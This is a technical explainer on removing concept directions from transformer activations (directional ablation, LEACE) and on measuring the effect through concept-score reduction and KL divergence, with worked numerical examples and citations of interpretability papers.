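# Measuring How Much a Concept Matters in a Transformer by Removing It: Concept-Score Reduction and KL Divergence

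## What does it mean to remove a concept from a transformer?

Directional ablation tests whether a language model relies on a concept, such as negation or the truth of a statement. A researcher finds the direction along which the model's activations differ between sentences that express the concept and sentences that do not, deletes whatever the activations contain along that direction, and lets the rest of the computation run. If the model relies on the concept, something downstream should change, which makes this a causal test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023), a general theory of such tests, covers concept erasure, the family of methods that includes directional ablation. It is harder to say exactly what should change. Researchers mostly measure either concept-score reduction or KL divergence, and the two often give conflicting results.

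### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses 29 models whose vectors have between 512 and 5,120 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token position at a time. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at a position is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is called an activation.

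At the end the model multiplies the last activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token: the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the model's probabilities for the next token are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The contents of the residual stream can affect the model's text only through these probabilities.

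### Concepts as directions

In the common view, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, each concept is spread over many entries of the vector, and different concepts share entries. Deleting one entry would therefore damage several concepts without cleanly removing any of them. A direction is a better candidate for removal because it is a fixed pattern across all the entries.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it, a property corresponds at least approximately to a single direction, and an activation's projection onto that direction varies monotonically with how strongly the property is present. The projection is the dot product $u\cdot h$ of the activation $h$ with the unit vector $u$ in that direction, and it measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes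 the direction as encoding which feature is present and the magnitude along it as encoding how strong that feature is.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) surveys earlier work that found approximately linear directions for sentiment, emotion, space and time, and the truth of factual statements. It is not fully clear why training produces them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites an argument by Jiang and colleagues that the next-token objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together promote them. Implicit bias is the training algorithm's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The model's last step is itself a set of dot products, which at least suggests a reason for linear directions.

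The hypothesis has known exceptions. Some directions carry over poorly from one phrasing to another, and *Representations in Motion* cites evidence that they can change greatly during a conversation. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, points to temporal concepts that models arrange in a circle. A circle requires at least two dimensions, so deleting one direction cannot remove such a concept.

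### Finding the direction

The usual recipe starts with two sets of sentences, one that expresses the concept and a matched one that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at some layer, and averages each set. The concept direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

$$u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

This is the difference in means. Suppose a toy model has three-number activations, which average (4, 3, 1) over sentences with the concept and (1, −1, 1) over the others. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $u$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

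Producing matched sentences used to be the bottleneck. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories instead. For each of 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, people supplied only a one-sentence description of the contrast. Two models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres, with matched stories starting from the same set-up. The resulting 2.07 million or so stories cost roughly $500. The researchers ran them through six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, averaged the residual stream over each story (leaving out its first 50 tokens), and subtracted the averages for one side from those for the other.

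The number of stories needed to estimate a direction depends on what the direction is for. With 8 stories for the concept and 8 for its opposite, the typical direction ranked an unseen story with the concept above one with its opposite 81 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But two directions from separate batches of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories, and above 0.99 between two halves of the full set. So a badly estimated direction can still classify well, but deleting it will remove the wrong thing from the model.

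The other common method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart, and use its weights as the direction. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, obtained a direction for harmfulness this way, using harmful questions and random text. Probes have the same weakness in small samples, and it may be worse. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared the difference in means with a ridge-regularized direction, which comes from a linear fit that penalizes large weights. The two separated test items about equally well, but across two halves of the data, the difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the ridge directions only 0.29.

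Both methods are limited by the sentences they use. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a direction as defined by a pair, a concept and its opposite, because the same concept paired with a different opposite gives a different vector. Henry ran into this with moral valence, where human raters found that the sentences meant to lack the concept were morally bad rather than neutral. The direction from those sentences runs from good to bad, so removing it removes that contrast rather than morality itself.

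### The ablation itself

Given a direction $u$, directional ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the operation widely known with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which reported that one direction accounts for refusal behaviour across 13 open models.

Suppose the toy model produces the activation $h$ = (3, 1, 2). With $u$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of $h$ onto $u$ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times $u$, or (1.56, 2.08, 0), from $h$ leaves $h'$ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The projection of $h'$ onto $u$ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. The third entry does not change because the third entry of $u$ is 0.

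Plenty of other changes would also bring the projection to zero. Setting the second entry to −2.25 and leaving the others alone does it, but moves the activation a distance of 3.25, where the formula moves it 2.6. In fact no change is smaller than the formula's. Li and colleagues prove this by treating ablation as an optimization problem: find the $h'$ closest to $h$ for which $u\cdot h' = 0$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the quantity to minimize is

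$$\lVert h' - h\rVert^2 + \lambda\, u\cdot h'$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h'$ to zero gives $2(h'-h) + \lambda u = 0$, so $h' = h - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}u$, and the change is along $u$. Because $u$ has length 1, substituting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = 2\,u\cdot h$, and the ablation formula follows. This is the smallest change in terms of distance, but its effect on later layers may still be large.

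Another reason to prefer the difference in means for removal is that ablating it makes the two class averages equal. In the toy example, ablating $u$ sends both averages, (4, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1), to (1.12, −0.84, 1). *Centered Ablation* (2026) proves that no other direction does this, because a projection removes a gap between averages only if the gap lies entirely along the direction projected out. Ablating a probe direction that points even slightly elsewhere makes that probe useless but leaves part of the gap.

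However, two classes with equal averages can still differ in spread or shape. Most models also rescale each activation according to its length before a layer uses it. *Centered Ablation* shows that, with this rescaling, making the averages equal requires a slightly different direction, a difference in means that weights each activation by its length after ablation.

### What the experimenter has to choose

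The formula leaves several choices open, including which layers to apply it to. Henry ablates at a few chosen layers to measure how good a direction is. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablates at every layer, so that no signal along the direction reaches later layers. Ablating at a single layer is a gentler test because later layers can add the concept back.

Ablating a concept at many layers requires choosing a direction for each layer. Henry compared concept directions at the start and end of the stretches of layers over which a concept forms, for 17 concepts in 29 models, and found an average cosine of 0.285. Two estimates at the same layer, from separate halves of the data, had a cosine of about 0.97 in most of the models he checked. Noise probably explains some of the difference, since he measured the 0.97 where the signal is strongest, but hardly all of it. A direction estimated at layer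 10 may therefore represent the concept poorly at layer 20.

Ablating a concept at more layers does not always remove more of it. For 42 combinations of concept and model, Henry tried every subset of the candidate layers. Ablating at all of them removed more than ablating at the best single layer in 13 of 16 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 26 cases for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that an early ablation shifts the later activations, so directions estimated on the intact model no longer fit them.

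A researcher can estimate a direction at one token position and remove it at others too. Henry estimates his at the final token of each sentence but ablates it at every position in the layer. Ablating at only one position would leave the concept at the others, where attention in later layers can still retrieve it.

The last choice is the value to which the projection goes. The formula above sets it to zero. The alternative is to set it to its average $c$ over some reference set of prompts:

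- **Zero:** $h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$
- **Average:** $h' = h - (u\cdot h - c)\,u$, where $c = u\cdot\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean activation over the reference set

The Lagrange multiplier derivation covers both, with the constraint changed from $u\cdot h' = 0$ to $u\cdot h' = c$. In the toy model, a reference set with equal numbers of both kinds of sentence has an average projection of 2.3. Setting the projection of (3, 1, 2) to 2.3 gives (2.82, 0.76, 2), which moves the vector by 0.3, compared with 2.6 when the projection is set to 0.

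That large difference has nothing to do with the concept. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to be its neutral state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives the arithmetic for attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part), and the same arithmetic applies to directions. Zeroing removes both the average and this input's deviation from it, here 2.3 and 0.3, while substituting the average removes only the deviation. If every input has a large projection, zeroing can push the model into states it never normally enters, and that alone can do harm. The drawback of using the average is that it depends on the choice of reference prompts.

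Both versions make the projection onto $u$ the same for every input, so it can no longer distinguish sentences with the concept from sentences without it. At the ablated layer, the two versions differ only by a constant shift, so any score that depends on the distance between the two classes of sentences is the same for both. Later layers still receive different vectors and may produce different outputs.

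### Two measurements

After the ablation, a researcher can test whether the concept is still readable by measuring the score reduction. A concept score is a number for how strongly the concept is present, and the score reduction is the share of that score that the ablation removes. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) trains a probe on intact sentence representations, projects a concept out of them, and records how far the probe's accuracy drops. It also removes a random direction for comparison. Henry's score is the separation, which is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes.

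The researcher can also test whether the ablation changes the model's predictions. This means running the same prompt with and without the ablation and comparing the two sets of next-token probabilities, usually with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for facts such as the capital and currency of China, though it ablates groups of learned features rather than single directions. Li and colleagues also use the KL divergence as one of several measures of how much a concept matters to the output.

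In Henry's experiments, removing the concept direction cut the separation at the model's final layer by 66.3 per cent on average, against 0.07 per cent for random directions. The average covers 472 combinations of concept and model, and leaves out 21, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which the ablation did not reduce the separation at all. This figure describes the model's internal geometry and doesn't show whether its behaviour changed. Henry had designed a large-scale test of the effect on behaviour but had not run it. *The Concept Allocation Zone* reports one behavioural pilot, in which ablating at the layer where the concept separates best did not suppress the behaviour more than a matched control did by more than chance could explain.

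A single-layer pilot by one researcher is limited evidence, and an intervention that does no better than a control may still have an effect. Even so, trying to remove a concept can sharply lower its score while hardly changing the next-token probabilities, or change those probabilities a good deal while leaving the score nearly unchanged.

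## How is the drop in a concept score computed?

Whatever the concept score is, the arithmetic that follows is a ratio. If the score is $s_{\text{int}}$ in the intact model and $s_{\text{abl}}$ after the ablation, then

$$\text{score reduction} = 1-\frac{s_{\text{abl}}}{s_{\text{int}}},\qquad \text{retained percentage} = 100\times\frac{s_{\text{abl}}}{s_{\text{int}}}$$

If ablation lowers a score from 2 to 0.5, the reduction is 75 per cent and the retained percentage is 25. A retained percentage above 100 means that the ablation raised the score, which Henry found in some GPT-2 models.

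A ratio like this makes sense only if a score of zero means that nothing is left of the concept. Accuracy doesn't meet this condition, because guessing gets half the answers right when there are two equally common classes. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports that a probe for toxic comments in Qwen2.5-3B fell to an accuracy of 58.1 per cent after the ablation, which it records as a drop of 30.1 per cent, so the probe must have started at about 83 per cent. Its advantage over the 50 per cent expected from guessing therefore fell by about three quarters.

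The remedy is to subtract the chance level $s_0$ from both scores first:

$$\text{score reduction above chance} = 1-\frac{s_{\text{abl}}-s_0}{s_{\text{int}}-s_0}$$

He, Li and colleagues (2026) make this correction for the AUC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of how to remove private attributes from shared image embeddings. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, counting ties as half, so its chance level is 0.5.

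The choice of score matters far more than the choice of ratio, though.

### Scores read from activations

The simplest internal score is the projection $u\cdot h$ itself. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2 models, scores each text by its highest token projection and computes the AUC over labelled texts. After directional ablation every token has the same projection, so all texts tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. This 100 per cent reduction confirms only that the subtraction worked.

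The projection can also understate how much concept information was present before removal. Henry compared projection onto the difference in means with a logistic-regression probe on 102 combinations of concept and model. The average AUC on unseen sentences was 0.965 for the projection and 0.998 for the probe. The two methods scored almost the same on most combinations, but in the 22 where the projection scored below 0.95, the probe's AUC was 0.119 higher on average. In those cases, a linear classifier could detect the concept even though the difference in means was a poor direction for reading it.

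Henry's main score is the separation, which needs no trained probe:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-\right)}}$$

$\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices within each class, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the variances of all the entries. The denominator therefore includes spread in every direction, even directions unrelated to the concept. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries, the class averages are 6 apart, and every entry has a variance of 1 within each class. Along the line that joins the averages, the classes are six standard deviations apart and hardly overlap, but the separation is only 6/64, or about 0.09. A low separation therefore doesn't mean that a concept is hard to read. The score is better suited to comparing one model before and after an ablation than to comparing models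 of different widths.

With a trained probe, the researcher can either apply the old probe, trained on intact activations, to the ablated ones, or train a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe may detect information that the ablation left behind, so the two scores can differ a lot.

### Reductions that hold by construction

In an example model, each activation has two entries. The activations average (2, 1) for sentences with the concept and (0, 0) for the others. Within each class, they follow a normal distribution in which the first entry has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Once the first entry is known, the second adds no information about the concept, so the best linear probe has direction (1, 0). It classifies 76 per cent of a balanced set correctly.

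Removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first entry to zero. The class averages become (0, 1) and (0, 0). The distance between them falls from $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, to 1, which is 45 per cent of the original. Removing the difference in means, which is (2, 1) scaled to length 1, reduces the distance to zero.

| Score | Intact | Probe direction removed | Difference in means removed |
|---|---|---|---|
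| Distance between class averages | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Separation | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the old probe | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a retrained probe | 76% | 69% | 50% |

So for the removal of the probe direction, the score reduction is 23 per cent by separation, 26 per cent by the retrained probe (above chance) and 100 per cent by the old probe. (Separation falls by less than the distance does because the ablation also removes the first entry's share of the spread. With thousands of entries that effect is tiny.)

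The old probe was bound to fail because it uses only the first entry, which is now the same for every sentence. The zeros in the last column were also certain, because ablating the difference in means always makes the class averages equal. This is true for any two sets of sentences, as long as the researcher measures the separation at the ablated layer and on the same sentences used to compute the direction. A researcher could therefore assign sentences to the two classes at random, ablate the difference in means, and report a score reduction of 100 per cent, even though the classes don't represent any concept.

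An old probe can also fall below chance even though the activations still carry the concept, and this is easy to misread as an especially thorough removal. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery*, a probe that labels film reviews as positive or negative fell from about 87 per cent accuracy to 5.9 per cent on ablated RoBERTa activations, a reduction of 93.2 per cent. Swapping its answers would make it about 94 per cent accurate, so the activations still carried the sentiment of the reviews. One likely reason for the reversal is that the experiment removes a different vector from each review, chosen according to the token that most influenced the model's prediction, so the removal depends on the class.

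### The equal-means theorem

On the data used to fit the direction, the result of a retrained probe can also be certain in advance, even though retraining seems like a stricter test because the probe can use anything that is left. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear classifier does better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, including the logistic loss usually used to train probes.

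For one half of the proof, let a linear probe's output be $b + w\cdot h$. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average output, $b + w\cdot\mu_{\text{class}}$. If the two classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average output, so always guessing that value does at least as well as using the probe.

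For the other half, suppose a constant guess is the best that a logistic probe can do. Let $p$ be the share of sentences with the concept, $\mu$ the average of all activations, and $z$ a label that is 1 for sentences with the concept and 0 for the rest. At the constant guess, the slope of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-z)\,h\right] = p\,(\mu-\mu_+)$$

The averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu$ must be equal, because otherwise the slope would not be zero and some small change to the weights would lower the loss.

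Directional ablation of the difference in means therefore guarantees that a linear probe, retrained to its optimum on the same sentences, cannot detect the concept. He and colleagues point out that such a probe gives every example the same output, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 by construction. They describe a common check on erasure methods, in which the experimenter trains a probe on the erased data and confirms that it performs at chance. This check is uninformative on the data used to fit the erasure, because the result is guaranteed.

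The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. Suppose each activation is a single number, equally often −1 and +1 for sentences with the concept and always 0 for the others. The two groups have the same average, so a trained logistic probe learns nothing. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 75 per cent of a balanced set correctly, and a rule that uses the square of the activation classifies every sentence correctly. That rule is nonlinear, as are the feed-forward layers of a transformer. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

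### Erasing by averages or by probes

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) divides linear erasure methods into covariance-based ones, which work from class averages, and predictive ones, which work from a probe. The oldest predictive method in common use is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains. The two-number example shows why it needs more than one round.

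In practice, INLP may need to delete many dimensions. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove part of speech, a concept with 18 classes, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a new classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes its formula reduces to

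$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_+-\mu_-,\quad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The vector $w$ is the direction of a standard linear probe. So LEACE measures the concept along the probe direction but subtracts along the difference in means. In the two-number example $w$ points along (1, 0), and the average squared change is 3.75, compared with 3.85 for directional ablation to the average. Directional ablation is still the smallest change that gives every single activation the same projection onto $u$. LEACE only has to make the class averages coincide, and that weaker requirement leaves room for a smaller edit.

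LEACE and directional ablation both delete the direction $\delta$. He and colleagues cite the result that projections which delete the same direction lead to identical predictions from linear models, provided the models are retrained to the optimum with no penalty on their weights. A linear probe retrained this way therefore makes the same predictions after either method. The model's later layers are not retrained and receive different vectors in the two cases, so they can respond differently.

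The most recent work examines the differences that can remain after erasure makes the overall averages equal. Suppose 80 per cent of negated sentences express negative sentiment but only 20 per cent of the others do. A researcher erases negation, and afterwards one coordinate averages 0.4 for negated negative sentences, 1.0 for other negative sentences, −0.6 for negated positive ones and 0 for other positive ones. The overall average is 0.2 both with and without negation, so the erasure is perfect by the theorem's standard, but among negative sentences alone the averages still differ by 0.6.

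He et al. prove that if a second label is statistically associated with the erased concept, and the second label's classes still have different averages after the erasure, then the concept's classes also still have different averages within at least one class of the second label. In their experiments with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, this within-class information survived LEACE in every model. It also survives SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE designed to protect the second label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages of the concept's classes within each class of the second label but leaves an overall difference between them.

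An experiment by Belrose and colleagues probably shows the same effect in text. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and examined a classifier that predicts each person's profession. The difference between its success rates on women and men, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, a reduction of 58 per cent. After they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the difference was 0.158, which is 20 per cent below the original. The erasure gave women and men the same average representation overall, but not necessarily within a profession such as nursing.

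### New data

These guarantees apply to the averages of the sentences used to compute the direction. For new sentences from the same source, the true averages differ slightly from these estimates, so the true direction also differs from the estimated one. If the angle between the two directions is $\theta$, ablating the estimated direction leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the gap between the true averages. A cosine of 0.99 between the two directions leaves 14 per cent of the gap, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44 per cent.

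He and colleagues rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance. They show that, for a strong concept, the squared gap that remains is then proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation and $n$ is the number of examples. The gap doesn't depend on the concept's strength because it consists of estimation error.

A retrained probe is therefore informative only if each step uses separate data. In their chest X-ray experiments, He and colleagues fit the eraser on one group of patients, train the probes on a second and test on a third. For matched sentences, Henry keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split, because they are minimal edits of each other and a probe could otherwise score well on a test sentence just by having trained on a nearly identical one.

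### Scores at a later layer

The guarantees also hold only at the ablated layer, because later layers can add the concept back. Henry therefore measures separation at the model's final layer, so his average reduction of 66.3 per cent is an empirical result rather than a mathematical consequence of the ablation.

The drop still depends on how far the ablated layer is from the layer where the score is taken. In the 42 cases where Henry tried every subset of the candidate layers, the deepest one was the best single layer to ablate 40 times. He thinks this is because a late ablation leaves the model few layers in which to rebuild the concept. Part of a large drop may therefore come from ablating close to where the score is taken.

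Each ablation changes the activations that later layers receive, so to remove a concept from every layer, an experimenter has to refit at each one. Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, run the altered activations through to the next layer, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the last layer.

### Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2

Henry's results for Gemma-2-2b show how much the measured effect of ablation can depend on the choice of score. Across the two Gemma-2 models in his sample, ablation reduced the separation at the final layer by an average of 38.6 per cent. This was the smallest reduction for any group of models, but it looks like a real effect. Held-out decodability, which measures how well a probe classifies sentences not used to fit it, barely changed on Gemma-2-2b, going from 0.948 before the ablation to 0.95 after it. On GPT-2, the same operation lowered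 it from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

Henry's explanation is that 250 pairs of sentences are too few to estimate the direction in Gemma-2-2b. Directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in the seven other models he checked. The differences between paired sentences also spread over many more axes in Gemma-2-2b (an effective number of 20 to 78, compared with 3 to 14 in other model families), which makes their average harder to estimate.

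The equal-means theorem supports him. If the ablation had removed the true difference in means, a linear probe should have scored near chance, no matter how many axes the concept occupied. A probe that still scores 0.95 on unseen sentences implies that much of that difference remained.

Henry also fitted a curve to the agreement between halves and extrapolated from it. Two estimates would reach a cosine of 0.95 with roughly 60 pairs each on GPT-2 and roughly 930 on Gemma-2-2b, and some concepts, such as deception, would need well over a thousand. He has not repeated the main ablation comparison with that many pairs. Decodability would quite plausibly then collapse on Gemma-2-2b as well, but nobody has shown it.

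*Geometric Evolution Maps* and *The Concept Allocation Zone* warrant some caution. Both are single-author preprints from May 2026, and their second versions, from August, withdraw several claims made in the first. One withdrawn claim attributed the Gemma-2 results to the way these models alternate between two kinds of attention. The decodability figures come from a companion validation paper by Henry, which *Geometric Evolution Maps* cites.

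### Scores read from the output

An output score measures how strongly the concept shows in what the model predicts or writes. One option is to list the tokens that express the concept and add up their probabilities:

$$P_C=\sum_{t\in C}p_t$$

Another is the logit difference between a token $a$ that fits the concept and a token $b$ that does not. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

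$$z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Probability and logit difference can give very different reductions for the same change. In a three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the first token expresses the concept and the ablation lowers its logit to 1. Its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.42, a reduction of 37 per cent. The logit difference between the first and second tokens falls from 1 to 0, a reduction of 100 per cent, but this means only that the two tokens are now equally likely, and the concept token is still tied for most likely. If the difference was close to zero in the intact model, the percentage reduction is unstable, so it's safer to report the change in logits.

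Both scores need a concept that has its own words. Negation does, but Henry notes that credibility, refusal and moral valence have no standard vocabulary. For these concepts, a researcher can have a second language model judge the text the model generates. In AXBENCH, the judge rates how well each response incorporates the concept as 0, 1 or 2, and rates fluency and relevance to the instruction separately. Wu and colleagues designed these ratings to test methods that add a concept, but the scale also works for removal. The fluency and relevance ratings matter even more for removal, because a model that writes gibberish after the ablation would get a concept rating of 0 and thus a perfect score reduction.

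Ablation in the middle of the model does not algebraically guarantee that these output scores will fall, so a fall in them is more informative than a fall in separation at the ablated layer. But the scores cover only the words or qualities chosen in advance. An ablation could double the probability of a hundred unrelated tokens without changing the logit difference between "not" and "very".

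## How is the change in the model's output computed?

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to list the relevant tokens first. If $p$ is the intact model's next-token distribution and $q$ is the ablated model's distribution for the same prompt, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

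The logarithm is positive for tokens that the ablation made less likely and negative for those it made more likely. The sum is the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In the earlier three-token example, the ablation lowered the first token's logit from 2 to 1, so the probabilities went from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.30, −0.13 and −0.05, which add up to 0.12 nats.

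The KL divergence is never negative, although single terms in its sum can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, because a likely token's term grows without bound as the ablation drives that token's probability towards zero.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the ablated model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. With the intact model first, the divergence is 1.61 nats. With the ablated model first, it is 0.64 nats, because the token that the ablation nearly eliminated has a weight of only 0.01. The two orders give nearly the same number for small changes, but for large ones a reader needs to know which order a paper uses.

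### Why not accuracy or perplexity?

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, chose the KL divergence because they wanted to measure how much a model's predictions change, regardless of the effect on task performance. Accuracy is too coarse for this because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one. It also requires a correct answer, which open-ended prompts don't have. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which ablates attention heads, uses the KL divergence for such prompts as a "task-agnostic proxy for behavioural impact".

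Perplexity is based on the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An ablation can raise or lower that probability, so its effects on different tokens can cancel in the average. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the effect does cancel for an attention head in the smallest GPT-2 that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. The head worsened next-token predictions almost as often as it improved them. KL divergence is never negative, so changes in either direction add to the average.

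The KL divergence equals the average rise in loss on tokens sampled from the intact model, but on human text the two measures can differ. For example, if the intact model gives the next token a probability of 0.0001 and the ablation halves it, the loss rises by 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is only about 0.00002 nats if the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. McDougall and colleagues consider this a flaw of the KL divergence. In their data, a large change in loss with almost no divergence was more common than the reverse.

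### From logits to divergence

Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which the ablation changes the logit of token $i$. The new probabilities are

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i+\delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\delta_j}}=\frac{p_i\,e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}}$$

The sum in the last denominator is the average of $e^{\delta}$ under the original distribution, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^\delta]$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(p_i/q_i)=\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^\delta]-\delta_i$, and averaging this over tokens gives an exact formula:

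$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\delta}\right]-\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$$

The divergence depends only on how the shifts differ between logits. If every logit shifts by the same constant, both terms change by that constant, so it cancels and the divergence is zero.

For small shifts, $e^\delta\approx 1+\delta+\delta^2/2$ and $\ln(1+x)\approx x-x^2/2$. Putting these in and dropping everything beyond the second order leaves

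$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}_p[\delta^2]-\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]^2\right)=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta)$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same leading term with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped, so their order hardly matters for small changes.

Suppose an ablation lowers by 0.2 the logits of a group of words that together hold half the probability. The shift is −0.2 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005 nats. If the ablation lowers the same logits by 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Doubling a small shift therefore quadruples the divergence. The divergence also depends on how probable the words are. If they hold only 1 per cent of the probability, lowering their logits by 0.2 gives a divergence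 of about 0.0002 nats, about 25 times less than when they hold half.

The approximation works well for moderate shifts. In the three-token example, where one logit fell by 1, it gives 0.111 nats, close to the exact 0.120. It fails for large shifts. If the tokens that hold half the probability each have their logits lowered by 5, the exact divergence is 1.8 nats, but the approximation gives 3.1.

If a researcher ablates the very last activation, and one ignores the model's final rescaling, the shift is $\delta_i=-(u\cdot h)(w_i\cdot u)$, where $w_i$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$. Then

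$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,(u\cdot h)^2\operatorname{Var}_{i\sim p}(w_i\cdot u)$$

So the divergence depends on how much the ablation removes and on how unevenly the direction affects the logits of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Because the projection is squared, the choice between zero and the average matters even more. In the toy model from the first section, where the two choices moved an activation by 2.6 and 0.3, zeroing produces about 75 times as much divergence as using the average, as long as both shifts are small enough for the approximation to hold.

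The same reasoning applies to ablations at earlier layers, but it also requires knowing how sensitive the final activation is to a small change in the earlier one. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the resulting prediction by adding small vectors at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Deleting a whole direction may move an activation much further than these small vectors did, so it is safer to measure the divergence for an ablation than to predict it.

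### Choices that change the figure

Two researchers can ablate the same direction in the same model and report KL divergences that differ by a factor of a hundred, mostly because they average them differently.

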